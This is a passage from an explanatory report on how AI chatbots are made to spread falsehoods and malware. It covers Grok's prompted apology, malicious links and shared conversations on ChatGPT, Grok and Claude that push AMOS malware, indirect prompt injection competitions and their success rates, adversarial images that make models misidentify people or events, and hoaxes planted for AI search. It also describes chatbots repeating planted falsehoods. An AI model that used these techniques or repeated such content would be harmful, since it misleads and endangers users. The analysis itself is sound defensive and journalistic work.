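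Anyone reading the thread could see that the apology meant little. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) points out that someone else asked Grok for "a defiant non-apology" and got one that dismissed the image as "just pixels". Others had the apology rewritten in the voice of a Star Wars character.

Many news outlets nevertheless treated the first version as a statement. The newsletter article *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (2026) lists examples. Newsweek's headline announced that Grok had apologized, Reuters's began with "Grok says", and CNBC reported that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. The Los Angeles Times ran Christopher's *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children*. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* called the text a "formal apology" and dated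 it to December 28, the day of the image, although the embedded post was dated January 1.

The Daily Beast mentioned that a user had demanded the apology. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) made clear that xAI hadn't posted it, but the article still began by saying Grok had "admitted" to generating the images.

The images were real, but the claim that xAI had accepted fault and was fixing the problem was false. When Reuters asked xAI for comment, it received an automatic reply reading "Legacy Media Lies". X's safety team published an official response on January 3 that blamed the users who had requested the images and did not apologize for how Grok worked, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Techdirt found no evidence of an admission or a fix, and cites a Wired review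 that counted at least 90 new images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes, days after the supposed apology.

Both critics treat the coverage as an elementary mistake about how chatbots work. They are right that a prompted apology isn't a corporate statement, but xAI had made that mistake easier to make. In July 2025 it used Grok's account to announce that it was removing the "MechaHitler" posts. The Decoder attributed that announcement to xAI, while Czopek attributed it to Grok. When a company's statements and a bot's generated replies come from the same account, reporters have to read the surrounding thread to tell them apart.

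The episode shows how an adversary might benefit from news coverage, though nothing suggests that the user who requested the apology meant to deceive the press. One public request led several major outlets to report a position that the company had never taken. Crawlers can access those articles, unlike many replies on X, and a search system that weighs credibility will probably rank an established news site above a social media thread. Corrections may not reach every copy. Reuters changed its headline and added reporting, but the page's URL still contained the original wording.

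### No complete case between companies

None of these accounts describes someone deliberately eliciting a falsehood from Grok that a different company's AI system then repeats. Such a case could have gone unreported, because the reporters were investigating Grok's behavior and had little reason to test its rivals for the same claims.

None of the closest cases shows a model absorbing a falsehood that someone deliberately planted through another company's bot. In the surname loop, one model absorbed another's output, but both belonged to xAI and nobody had planned the result. The accusations against Musk were deliberate, but the reports document their spread only on X and in the news. ChatGPT's false details about the historian Richard Evans came from another company's product, Grokipedia, but no one has shown that a person planted them.

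An ordinary false reply would also face practical obstacles to being indexed. Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of 39,304. About 95% of the replies had no reposts. Some had disappeared by then, and in most of the deleted cases the researchers checked, the user's question was gone too. A crawler has few ways to find a reply that few people see, copy or link to.

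The July posts, the accusations and the apology got past these limits because they were outrageous enough that people copied them outside X. The attention also brought corrections and, in July, a change to Grok's instructions. People would copy a dull falsehood about an obscure subject less often. But if a crawler did collect it, it could fill a data void, and reporters would be much less likely to notice if another chatbot repeated it.

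## Malware spread through Grok replies and shared chatbot conversations

In September 2025 Nati Tal, head of research at the security company Guardio, described how advertisers on X were making money by getting Grok to post links to harmful sites in its public replies. X's rules kept those links out of the ads. By December criminals were also using shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations to spread malware, and in 2026 they turned to pages on Claude's website. Each scheme falsely presented a link or an instruction as safe.

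### Links that X's ad checks missed

To limit malicious advertising, X allows only text, images and video in promoted posts. According to The Hacker News, malicious advertisers got around this by promoting videos with adult content as bait and putting a link in a small field below the player, which X apparently did not scan. Someone then tagged Grok under the ad and asked about the video. Grok read the field and posted the link in its reply, where people could click it. The links led through dubious advertising networks to fake CAPTCHA tests, programs that steal data, and other scams.

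BleepingComputer's *Threat actors abuse X’s Grok AI to spread malicious links* says the advertisers "likely" asked the questions themselves. That makes sense, since the ad they had paid for was of little use without its link, but neither report offers proof.

Grok's answer was accurate in a narrow sense, because the link was in the field. The danger was that readers would take the reply as a recommendation from X's own assistant. Checking the reply for accuracy would have missed the problem, but checking the link against a list of known malicious sites might have caught it. The field contained no instructions to Grok, so this was not the indirect prompt injection that researchers test in experiments.

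Guardio told The Hacker News that it had found hundreds of accounts doing this within a few days, each with hundreds or even thousands of similar posts. The accounts seemed to post nonstop for several days until X suspended them. The reports don't include how many people clicked on a link or lost data. Most of Grok's replies have small audiences, but paid promotion got these in front of more people. Tal mentioned one promoted post with millions of impressions, and anyone who opened its replies could find Grok's answer.

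Tal also said that Grok's reply had "amplified" the link "in SEO and domain reputation". SEO, or search engine optimization, means making pages rank higher in search results. His reasoning is plausible, since a search engine may treat a link from a prominent account as a sign that a site matters. But Guardio observed only the ads, Grok's answers and the sites behind the links, and Tal inferred the effect on search. The reports include no rankings from before and after a reply, and they don't establish that search engines could read the replies.

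Tal's original post, which ForkLog reproduces, also claimed that X did not scan for malicious links at all. An outsider can see that some links got through, but not what X checks. Tal reported the problem to X and told BleepingComputer he had unofficial confirmation that Grok's engineers had received his report. X did not answer BleepingComputer's questions.

### How shared conversations reached search engines

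A shared conversation gives an attacker more room than a reply on X, and search engines have indexed many of them. In August 2025, Forbes (2025) found that Google had, by its own estimate, indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations. Grok's share button did not warn users that this could happen. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI had been more careful. ChatGPT users had to choose to make a conversation searchable, and a notice explained what that meant, yet more than 4,500 conversations still appeared in Google. *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) puts the number of exposed ChatGPT conversations at almost 100,000 but does not explain the difference.

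OpenAI withdrew the option shortly before the Grok conversations came to light. Its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, called it "a short-lived experiment" and said the company was trying to get the indexed pages removed from search engines, as Fortune reported. Users could still create share links. Google had removed conversations with its chatbot, Bard, from search results in 2023, while Meta still allowed search engines to index shared conversations in August 2025.

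Nolan's 2025 article, citing Forbes, reports that some marketers were discussing whether a business could use the Grok pages to influence search results by scripting conversations that mentioned its products. This is close to deliberate seeding, but with advertising instead of misinformation. It was unclear whether the tactic would work, and Google might have treated the pages as spam.

The Grok figure shows that search engines will index shared conversations in large numbers without anyone promoting them. It is weak evidence of how high those conversations rank, because a page can stay indexed for years without appearing near the top of a common search.

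### The conversation that infected a Mac

On December 5, 2025, the security company Huntress investigated an alert about Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS), a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency from Macs. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* reports that the Mac's owner had searched Google for a way to free up disk space and found two conversations near the top of the page, one with ChatGPT and one with Grok.

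Both conversations were on the AI companies' real websites and presented a harmful command as a safe way to clean up the computer. The Mac's owner opened the ChatGPT conversation and ran the command. It downloaded a program that asked for the Mac's password, used the password to take full control, and installed AMOS so that it would start again after a reboot.

The company found similar results when it reworded the search in several ways. It concluded that an attacker had created a real ChatGPT conversation and then shared it. Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) explains that the attackers had steered ChatGPT into writing the guide and could then share a short, clean version, which looked like helpful advice and didn't show readers how it had been obtained.

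The owner had little reason to be suspicious. The web address was genuine, and the page looked like any other ChatGPT conversation. The attackers had chosen a task for which a command is a normal solution, and people often copy commands from support forums to fix their computers. Apple's built-in protection, Gatekeeper, checks downloaded apps but not commands pasted into the Mac's Terminal.

Pages of this kind had one visible clue that a stranger had produced them. Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* describes a similar ChatGPT page with a line above the text identifying it as a copy of a conversation with an anonymous user. Readers who don't know how sharing works might still think that OpenAI had published a guide, or that ChatGPT had given the advice without being steered.

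### Search ranking or paid ads

Accounts differ on how the two conversations reached the top of Google. Huntress blamed "SEO poisoning", meaning that the attackers had manipulated Google's ordinary ranking. But Huntress wrote in the same article that both results appeared "above organic results", where Google usually places ads.

Malwarebytes discussed the case a week later under a headline about Google ads, but wrote in the article that criminals either pay for a sponsored result or use SEO to push the conversation up the rankings. Its picture of such an ad came from Kaspersky, which had found a separate campaign, so it can't show what happened in Huntress's case.

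Kaspersky (2025) reported that attackers bought Google ads aimed at people looking for Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. The ads led to a shared ChatGPT conversation that posed as an installation guide and delivered the same malware, AMOS.

Huntress's *The AI Attack Surface* (2026) again attributes the ranking in its December case to SEO poisoning and describes shared conversations as pages that search engines can crawl and index. But it also says that both this case and a later campaign involved sponsored results, so ads are the likelier explanation, or at least part of it. OpenAI had also withdrawn its search option a few months before the December case, which makes it less likely that a new ChatGPT conversation rose to the top unaided. Huntress got the same result with several versions of the search, but that doesn't settle the matter, since an advertiser can pay to appear for many phrases.

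An ordinary search result has to be in Google's index, where an AI search service that uses the same index could also find it. Google displays an ad because someone has paid for it, whether or not the page is indexed, and the ad disappears when the payment stops. Keeping shared pages out of search therefore wouldn't necessarily prevent an ad from leading to one. A page can stay online after its search listing is gone. Nolan found that many of the Claude conversations that surfaced in July 2026 still opened for anyone who had the link, even after the search that had revealed them stopped working.

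### Claude pages and a fake ChatGPT outage

Ads played a clearer part in the campaigns of 2026. In February, AdGuard, a company that sells ad blockers, found Google ads leading to artifacts, Anthropic's name for pages that users can build with Claude and publish on its website. The pages, described in AdGuard's *Claude-linked Google ads dupe macOS users into installing malware*, imitated the installation guide for Homebrew, a tool popular with software developers. Installing the real Homebrew also involves pasting in a command, so the malicious instructions did not look out of place.

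Two of the pages together received about 25,000 visits, according to their own counters. AdGuard could not tell how many visitors ran the command. Anthropic took one page down 16 hours after AdGuard reported it, but the other was still online when AdGuard published its account. A notice said that users had created the content, but it was in small, faint print and did not appear on phones. By February 13 the attackers were using the same method on the note-taking service Evernote, which suggests that they valued a trusted web address more than anything specific to a chatbot.

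Trend Micro's *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign* describes another group's campaign, which ran ads from April 8 to June 14. ClickFix is the security industry's name for tricks that persuade people to run a harmful command themselves. The attackers first set up imitation download pages on GitLab, which hosts software projects and websites. In May they switched to shared Claude conversations, some of which posed as Apple Support, and from May 21 Trend Micro saw them use only shared conversations.

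The shared conversations accounted for 626 of the roughly 2,500 visits that Trend Micro recorded. The company counted visits rather than infections, though it calls the visitors victims. By moving to Claude's website, the attackers avoided using a suspicious address that a browser or a careful reader might have noticed. Anthropic banned the accounts and disabled the conversations after Trend Micro alerted it.

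A campaign from May relied even less on what a chatbot had written. Maharaj (2026), in *LLMShare*, describes a page on ChatGPT's website that looked like an official notice saying the service was overloaded and visitors should download the desktop app. The attacker made the page with a ChatGPT feature that displays code as a working web page. A button led to a copy of OpenAI's download page on another site, which supplied malware. People reached the notice through search ads, often after searching for ChatGPT. Maharaj's company, Push Security, also found that the download site showed automated scanners a harmless page about a different business.

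In July an artifact on Claude's website posing as a download page for Claude's desktop app reached at least 29 organizations in two days, according to IT Security Guru's *FakeAgent Campaign* (2026). This time the ad ran on Bing. Anthropic soon removed the artifact, but Huntress continued to see infections from the same download site through August. The artifact was only the first step in the attack, and the attackers could apparently replace it.

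Huntress treats an August campaign that offered a fake download of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, as another version of the December attack. *When Trust Becomes the Payload in a Fake Codex ClickFix Campaign* (Osmani and Waizel, 2026) shows that the campaign's ads led to pages built with Google Sites, a free website builder, so the campaign is not evidence about public-facing bots.

Shared conversations also seem to be a small part of this kind of crime. The security company Sophos reviewed its own cases from the year up to June 2026 and found 38 in which attackers used or exploited AI. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* classifies 30 of them as impersonation of AI software, mostly through fake installers, and describes only one case with a shared ChatGPT link. An attacker can imitate an AI company by building a fake website, without getting a bot to say anything.

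### Whether other AI systems repeated the content

These campaigns provide good evidence for publication but much weaker evidence for indexing.

| Campaign | Elicitation | Publication | Indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok replies, September 2025 | Yes, though Grok repeated the link accurately | Yes, on X | Tal's claim, without published evidence |
| ChatGPT and Grok conversations, December 2025 | Yes | Yes, on the companies' own sites | Possible, but ads may explain the placement |
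| Shared Claude conversations, 2026 | Probably, though the prompts are unknown | Yes | Not shown, because readers came through ads |
| Claude artifacts and the fake ChatGPT notice, 2026 | Unclear, because users may have supplied the content | Yes | Not shown, because readers came through ads |

The table omits absorption because none of the reports describes another AI system repeating the content. In each documented case, the last reader was a person. As with Grok's posts, the investigators had little reason to test other chatbots, so they could have missed occasional cases of repetition.

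The pages may also have disappeared before AI search picked them up. Huntress notes that such campaigns can last only hours or days before the AI company removes the content, and AI search can take days to pick up a new page, as in Liu and colleagues' tests. An ad could bring the attackers readers immediately.

The closest known case is a campaign Microsoft (2026) investigated that secretly used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In April 2026, Microsoft saw reports that chatbots had given users links to the attackers' sites when asked where to download certain programs. Traffic records for the sites also suggested that some visitors may have come from chatbots. Microsoft bases the connection to chatbots on "observed patterns and correlated data sources" and says its example does not indicate a systemic problem with any AI service. The attackers had built the sites to look like those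 of real software makers, so even if chatbots recommended them, they were linking to the attackers' own pages rather than repeating another bot's public answer.

A second AI system may also be more likely to catch a harmful command than an ordinary falsehood. ChatGPT had written the instructions in the shared conversation, but when Kaspersky asked it whether to follow them, it said they were unsafe. An AI search service might reject the page for the same reason, whereas a false date or an invented museum contains nothing dangerous for it to detect.

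## Experiments on making bots assert falsehoods

People in these incidents who tried to make a bot state a falsehood either asked for it or left false text where the bot would read it. Researchers have tested two other methods that an honest user of the bot would probably not notice. One is to hide instructions in a web page or document. The other is to alter a picture so that the model responds to something other than what people see in it.

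### Instructions hidden in a page

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which a stranger manipulates a chatbot by writing something that it later reads on another person's behalf. Researchers had previously assumed that anyone manipulating a chatbot was also its user, but this no longer held once chatbots could fetch web pages.

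Researchers tested hidden text on small applications they had built on OpenAI's models and on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which then ran on GPT-4. In one demonstration, the hidden text made Bing Chat summarize search results incorrectly. In another, it slanted the chatbot's answers toward conservative or liberal views, often on political topics that the text had not mentioned. Bing Chat had a filter that ended a conversation when a user typed certain manipulative messages, but it did not stop similar text in a web page.

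The wrong summaries would be of limited use to someone who wants to spread a particular falsehood, because the researchers did not choose which errors Bing Chat made. They published examples of these answers but no success rates. To avoid planting anything on the public web, they put the hidden text in local pages, which Bing Chat read through a browser sidebar. The experiments therefore did not test whether the search engine would find such a page or select it over others.

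The weakness arises because a language model receives instructions and data in a single stream of text, which Rijo (2026) calls "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens" in *Explaining prompt injection*. Developers can label where a page begins and ends, but those labels are also text, and the model has to learn to treat them as boundaries.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the page about Little Quennock's umbrella museum, and the page contains a sentence telling AI assistants what to write. The model should treat that sentence as part of the material it is summarizing. But it was also trained to follow instructions, and it has to work out from context whose instructions to follow.

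Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, gives a harmless example. He asked two assistants, Claude and Codex, to write answer sheets for an algebra quiz with five printed questions. The file also contained a sixth question that was invisible on the page, and both assistants solved it even though they noticed something odd about the document. Their algebra was correct, but the document had changed the task, which only the user should have been able to do.

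### How well recent models resist hidden instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts at indirect prompt injection against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or roughly 3%. To succeed, an attempt generally had to make the model do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

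Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, because participants could read the whole conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less. But a bot that reads thousands of outside texts a day could fail often even at a rate of 0.5%.

Newer models have done better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a set of attacks from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%.

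The Decoder reports a similar improvement at Anthropic. On a Gray Swan test, also with 15 attempts, the success rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, and no attack worked in 129 browser scenarios. The two companies' figures come from different sets of attacks, so they can't show which model is safer.

The success rate of attacks on a single model can also vary widely with the task. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model was controlling a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. A low rate in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist attacks as a reply bot on a social network.

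Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, found a much higher average of 19.6% across 19 models, with individual models ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. They tested agents that typed commands into a computer, and they included old or small models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the average is weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

Nguyen and colleagues also did not count an attack as successful if the model merely noticed or quoted the planted text. That rule is sensible for an agent that might leak a password, but it makes such tests a poor fit for studying public falsehoods, because a public-facing bot can do harm just by quoting. In August 2026 Grok repeated an accusation that users had put in their own profiles, and in the scheme Guardio found, it only had to repeat a link.

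The competition likewise tested harmful actions, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read so that the user would miss it. Neither study measured how often a bot publishes a falsehood. Resistance to hidden commands may not help much to prevent this, since a model can ignore every command on a page and still repeat a false statement from it. For example, when Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on all the models, Grok 4 was among the more resistant, behind the Claude models. But Grok 4 has also given its surname as "MechaHitler" after finding the meme in a web search.

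### Altered pictures and "authority laundering"

A picture can mislead a model without containing any instructions. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested pictures altered so slightly that a person would still see the original subject, but a model responded as if they showed something else. They tested six production models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

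The researchers call this danger "authority laundering" because the falsehood, like laundered money, appears to come from a respectable source. The model's answer accurately reflects what it perceives, and readers trust the answer because the model is usually right. The adversary depends on that trust to make a false claim credible.

The fault lies in how the model processes the picture. Training the model to refuse harmful requests or ignore hidden commands doesn't prevent this, because the request is harmless and there are no hidden commands.

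To test false narratives, Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks and the selection of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz-Birkenau. They asked each model five times whether each event was real, for a total of 40 answers per model. To test false identifications, they took photographs of ten public figures and altered each one toward each of the other nine people, producing 90 pictures.

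| Model | Called a real event fake | Named the person the researchers had chosen | Failed to name the person shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | Excluded | Excluded |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Excluded | Excluded |

The Gemini row combines two versions, one for each task. Zhang and colleagues left GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of the identification test because both declined to identify people in pictures.

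Claude resisted best on the historical photographs, but it still called a real event fake in 15 of its 40 answers. For seven of the eight photographs, every model gave the false verdict at least once in five tries. A reader who saw only one answer could not tell that the model might answer differently the next time.

A weakness of the results for the historical photographs is that some of the "fake" verdicts may have come from models detecting that the file had been tampered with. ChatGPT said the moon landing image appeared "altered / synthetic", which was true of the copy it had received, though false of the landing. Comparison pictures with equally visible but meaningless changes would help show whether the models were detecting tampering or being misled about the events, but the published rates include no such comparison. In either case, the answer would appear to a reader on X to support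 the conspiracy theory.

The identification results avoid this problem, since detecting an alteration would not lead a model to name one particular wrong person. They also show that hiding someone's identity is much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. Gemini failed to name the person shown in 84.4% of cases but gave the intended wrong name in only 22.2%. To spread a specific accusation, an adversary would need the model to give the intended wrong name.

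Claude's refusal to identify people was also unreliable. In one test, the researchers altered a screenshot of a news article about an arrest so that models would see Elon Musk in it. Grok 4.2 and Qwen named Musk in all five attempts, while Claude and GPT declined to name anyone. The researchers then altered an article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki in the same way, with Ahn's name still in the text. This time Claude, GPT and all the other models except Llama named Musk in every attempt. Llama correctly identified Ahn. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the earlier refusals had more to do with the article's criminal subject matter than with a general rule about naming people.

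Claude did no better with a question about medicine. The researchers altered a picture of an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects so that models would mistake it for a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models, including Claude, said in all five attempts that the pictured product was safe to take during pregnancy. The sixth, Gemini, recognized the drug and gave a warning.

Text in a picture often helped the models resist the attacks, and altering only the photograph in a news screenshot fooled none of them. Even when the researchers had altered the whole screenshot, asking what the article said about the person led the model to read the headline and identify the person correctly. Long answers could also weaken an attack by exposing the model's mistake. When Grok wrongly warned that an ordinary painkiller was unsafe in pregnancy, its explanation named the acne drug it had mistaken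 the painkiller for.

The changes were also somewhat visible, especially in high-resolution pictures. When Zhang and colleagues showed models an original and its altered copy side by side, the models identified them as different people. The models correctly picked out the manipulated picture when asked, but still did not connect it with the original.

### A false report of a death

Zhang and colleagues also asked what an adversary could achieve with complete control over what a model sees. In their example, people see a headline announcing a billionaire's death, while Grok perceives the same picture as a photograph of Elon Musk.

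The trick fails if someone asks Grok who died. A photograph of Musk is no evidence that he is dead, and when Grok checks the news, it finds no report of his death and rejects the claim. Changing the picture again wouldn't help, because an honest answer depends on facts that Grok can look up elsewhere.

If someone instead asks who is in the picture, Grok correctly names Musk and has no reason to check whether he is alive. Anyone reading the thread sees a headline about a dead billionaire, a question and Musk's name, and may conclude that Grok has confirmed his death, even though Grok never said that anyone had died.

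The outcome therefore depends on who asks the question. A reader who wanted to check the headline would probably ask about the death, and Grok's access to news would help. An adversary who also writes the question can choose one that makes Grok's answer misleading. A fact-check of Grok's reply alone might miss the problem, because the false claim comes from reading the reply together with the picture.

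This example would probably not spread far beyond X. A crawler that saved only the reply's text would collect Musk's name but nothing about a death. A verdict that the moon landing was fake states a claim in words, so another AI system could repeat it more easily, as long as the reply or the surrounding text identified the event.

### Laboratory routes and ordinary questions

Most of the earlier incidents didn't require a prepared picture or instructions hidden in a page. Daniel Griffin asked chatbots to summarize a paper that didn't exist, and they did. A user who wanted an apology from Grok asked for one. Full Fact's reporters wanted correct answers and asked Grok neutral questions, but still got major errors. An adversary who needs only to get any false statement from a bot has little reason to use the more elaborate methods.

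The methods tested in the laboratory hide the adversary's role better. Anyone who opened the Grok thread could see that a user had asked it to apologize. With an altered photograph, readers would see a familiar picture, a reasonable question and a confident answer. The person asking could be a stranger with no part in the deception, since asking Grok to verify a post is already one of the most common ways people use it. Hidden instructions can similarly affect a user who has done nothing unusual.

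Unlike vague or mistaken questions, the altered pictures also gave the researchers some control over the error. Zhang and colleagues consider their success rates a lower bound, because they used only long-known techniques and a real attacker could test many pictures before posting one. But they chose suitable pictures by hand, so the rates would not apply to every photograph an attacker might want to use. They write that such attacks may yet appear outside the laboratory. They reported their findings to xAI in February 2026 and had received no response by publication.

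None of these studies tested whether a search engine indexed the false answers or whether another AI system repeated them. Greshake and colleagues mentioned that search chatbots had already cited one another's errors without any adversary, but they did not try to reproduce this. The competition took place in prepared scenarios, with no public page for a crawler to find.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing search when they submitted altered pictures to reverse image search, which looks for pages related to a picture. An altered photograph of Donald Trump led Google to return results about Musk. This shows that a bot can't always correct a false identification by searching for the picture, because the search may make the same mistake. Whether Google would index a bot's false answer remains unclear from this result.

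The same result would make absorption harder to prove, because two AI systems could each misread the same altered photograph. An investigator would need to know whether the second system had seen the photograph or only the text.

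## Hoaxes and propaganda that people planted for AI search

The laboratory studies stopped once a bot had given a false answer. In early 2026 two people tested the later steps by putting false stories on their own websites and asking AI search about them. A few months later, a Reddit group's running joke reached the public in the same way. People published all of these stories themselves, so the hoaxes are better evidence about indexing and absorption than about elicitation. The same is true of state propaganda, which researchers have tested on chatbots more systematically.

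### A Google update that never happened

In 2025 Lily Ray, a search engine optimization (SEO) consultant, asked Perplexity for news about her field, and it described a Google ranking update from that September that never happened. Both pages it cited were AI-written articles on SEO agencies' blogs. In *The AI Slop Loop*, Ray suggests that the false claim began in one such article and that other sites with automated publishing copied it until it looked established. She did not trace the copies, so this remains a theory. Months later, ChatGPT and Google's AI search were still describing the update as real.

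In January 2026 she planted an error of her own, an AI-generated article on her blog about another nonexistent update, with an absurd detail about leftover pizza. Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews presented the update as fact. When she asked about the pizza, it repeated that detail and connected it to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. No other site had made the claim, so this is strong evidence that AI Overviews had used her article. ChatGPT also repeated the story but noted that the announcement didn't match Google's official communications.

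As in Daniel Griffin's case, a bot wrote the false text and a person put it online, but Ray did so to see whether AI search would repeat it. The article spread further than she wanted. Other sites copied it automatically, it appeared in people's news feeds, and she deleted it.

### The hot-dog champion

Ray's blog is well known in her field and many other sites link to it, so she wondered whether its reputation had helped. She had told Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, about the problem, and he tried the same thing on a personal site with little traffic. He spent 20 minutes writing an article that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that he had made up.

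Schneier (2026), in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes Germain as saying that less than 24 hours later, the Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were all repeating his claim, while Anthropic's Claude was not. Despite the title of Schneier's post, the hoax almost certainly worked through retrieval, because training is too slow to explain answers that appeared within a day.

Some answers mentioned that the article might be a joke. After Germain added a statement that the article was serious, the chatbots seemed to treat it as more reliable for a while. Their answers apparently depended partly on the author's own description of the page, which is poor evidence when the author is trying to deceive them.

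He also wrote about traffic police who were supposedly talented at hula-hooping. During a Scientific American podcast interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host searched for the topic and read out an AI Overview that named two of his invented officers. Unusually among these cases, someone other than the hoaxer had reproduced the result.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival page declaring herself the winner of a later contest in Paris, but the AI answer still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because his claim had by then also appeared in his BBC article and several blog posts. He had said in the article that the claim was untrue, so his debunking may have helped his hoax, as Griffin's disclaimer may have helped Griffin's.

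Coverage of a hoax can also improve chatbots' answers. On the day of Schneier's post, an anonymous commenter pasted in a Grok reply that described Germain as the "self-proclaimed" champion and his page as deliberately fake. The extra articles had kept his name prominent, but they also gave chatbots the information to describe the hoax correctly.

### Why one page can be enough

Both hoaxes filled a data void, a question that few web pages address. The term first described a weakness of search engines, and it applies equally to chatbots that search the web.

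Search ranking is relative, so a page can come first just by matching the query better than the alternatives. Germain cites Plato's ideas as a subject that AI search handles well, because countless sources give the same account. A new page with a false claim about Plato would have to outrank many established ones. Germain's hot-dog page had no such competition, so a site that would normally rank far down the list could come first.

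The void also causes a problem when the language model writes its answer. If a false passage about Plato were retrieved, the model would probably receive accurate passages too and could detect the conflict. In the hot dog case, every relevant passage came from the hoax. The model could still have responded that one personal website was too little evidence, but it had no accurate source to use instead.

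A data void also often limits the harm, since people tend not to write about subjects that nobody looks up. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on Germain's topic. Google made a similar point to the BBC. According to Ray, the company said data voids can produce poorer results and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in those cases. She replied that the product had already been public for two years and that hundreds of millions of people were reading its answers.

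Google's defense holds for the hot dog hoax but not for every obscure question, because a rare question can still matter a great deal to the people who ask it. Germain found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study its maker had put online, and financial answers that drew on sponsored articles. He also cites research in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind, and in about 44% of cases it cited a page where a company ranked itself first. Many pages exist on subjects like these, so self-serving sources can reach AI answers even when there is no data void.

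In May 2026 Google changed the introduction to its spam policies. In a statement about the change, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026), the company said the policies "also apply to generative AI responses in Google Search". *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026), an article on the BBC's reporting, explains that Google called this a clarification of rules it was already enforcing. If so, the rules already covered AI Overviews when the feature repeated Ray's and Germain's stories earlier in the year. A spam policy gives Google grounds to act against a deceptive page, but Google's systems still have to recognize the deception.

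### How DuckDuckGo's AI came to report Trump's death

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist feature repeated a third hoax, that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President JD Vance, who had supposedly died of it too. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) traces the story to r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members invent falsehoods for AI systems to absorb. Vance's death was one of their favorite jokes. The group began in January and had 46,000 followers by August, according to *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026).

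The Reddit joke may have reached DuckDuckGo through a site called WKNA49, which published it as news. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that Search Assist cited this article alongside an ABC News report about an Ohio man who had died of rabies, which didn't mention Trump. A reader who saw only the source names might have been reassured by ABC News.

Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) adds that WKNA49 itself appears to run largely on AI. If so, the site worked as a public-facing bot that read invented posts and published a false article, which another company's AI then repeated. This would be the closest known case to one in which people deliberately plant a falsehood through one company's bot and another company's AI absorbs it. The Grok incidents did not show that full sequence.

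The published accounts don't establish how WKNA49 produced its article, and nothing suggests that the Reddit users were targeting that site in particular. Search Assist may also have drawn on Reddit directly. Dellinger points out that AI systems cite Reddit more and more often, and says the false answer was partly the AI's fault because it invented connections between its sources.

A data void can exist even around a sitting president. AdNews reports that the false answer appeared when users asked whether Trump was dead. Thousands of recent articles implied that he was alive, but news outlets don't normally publish stories saying that the president has not died. The false article answered the question directly, so a system that matches passages to questions could rank it above ordinary news about him. The snippet about Kenya had a similar advantage in 2023.

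DuckDuckGo said Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked". It corrected the answer and planned further updates. The company relies on models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, several of them small, but it is unclear from the reports which one wrote the answer. Reddit told AdNews it had taken no action against the group because its content "is clearly satire". That is a reasonable judgment about how people read the posts on Reddit, but the story reached WKNA49's readers, and any software that collected it, without the surrounding jokes.

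### The dispute over the Pravda network

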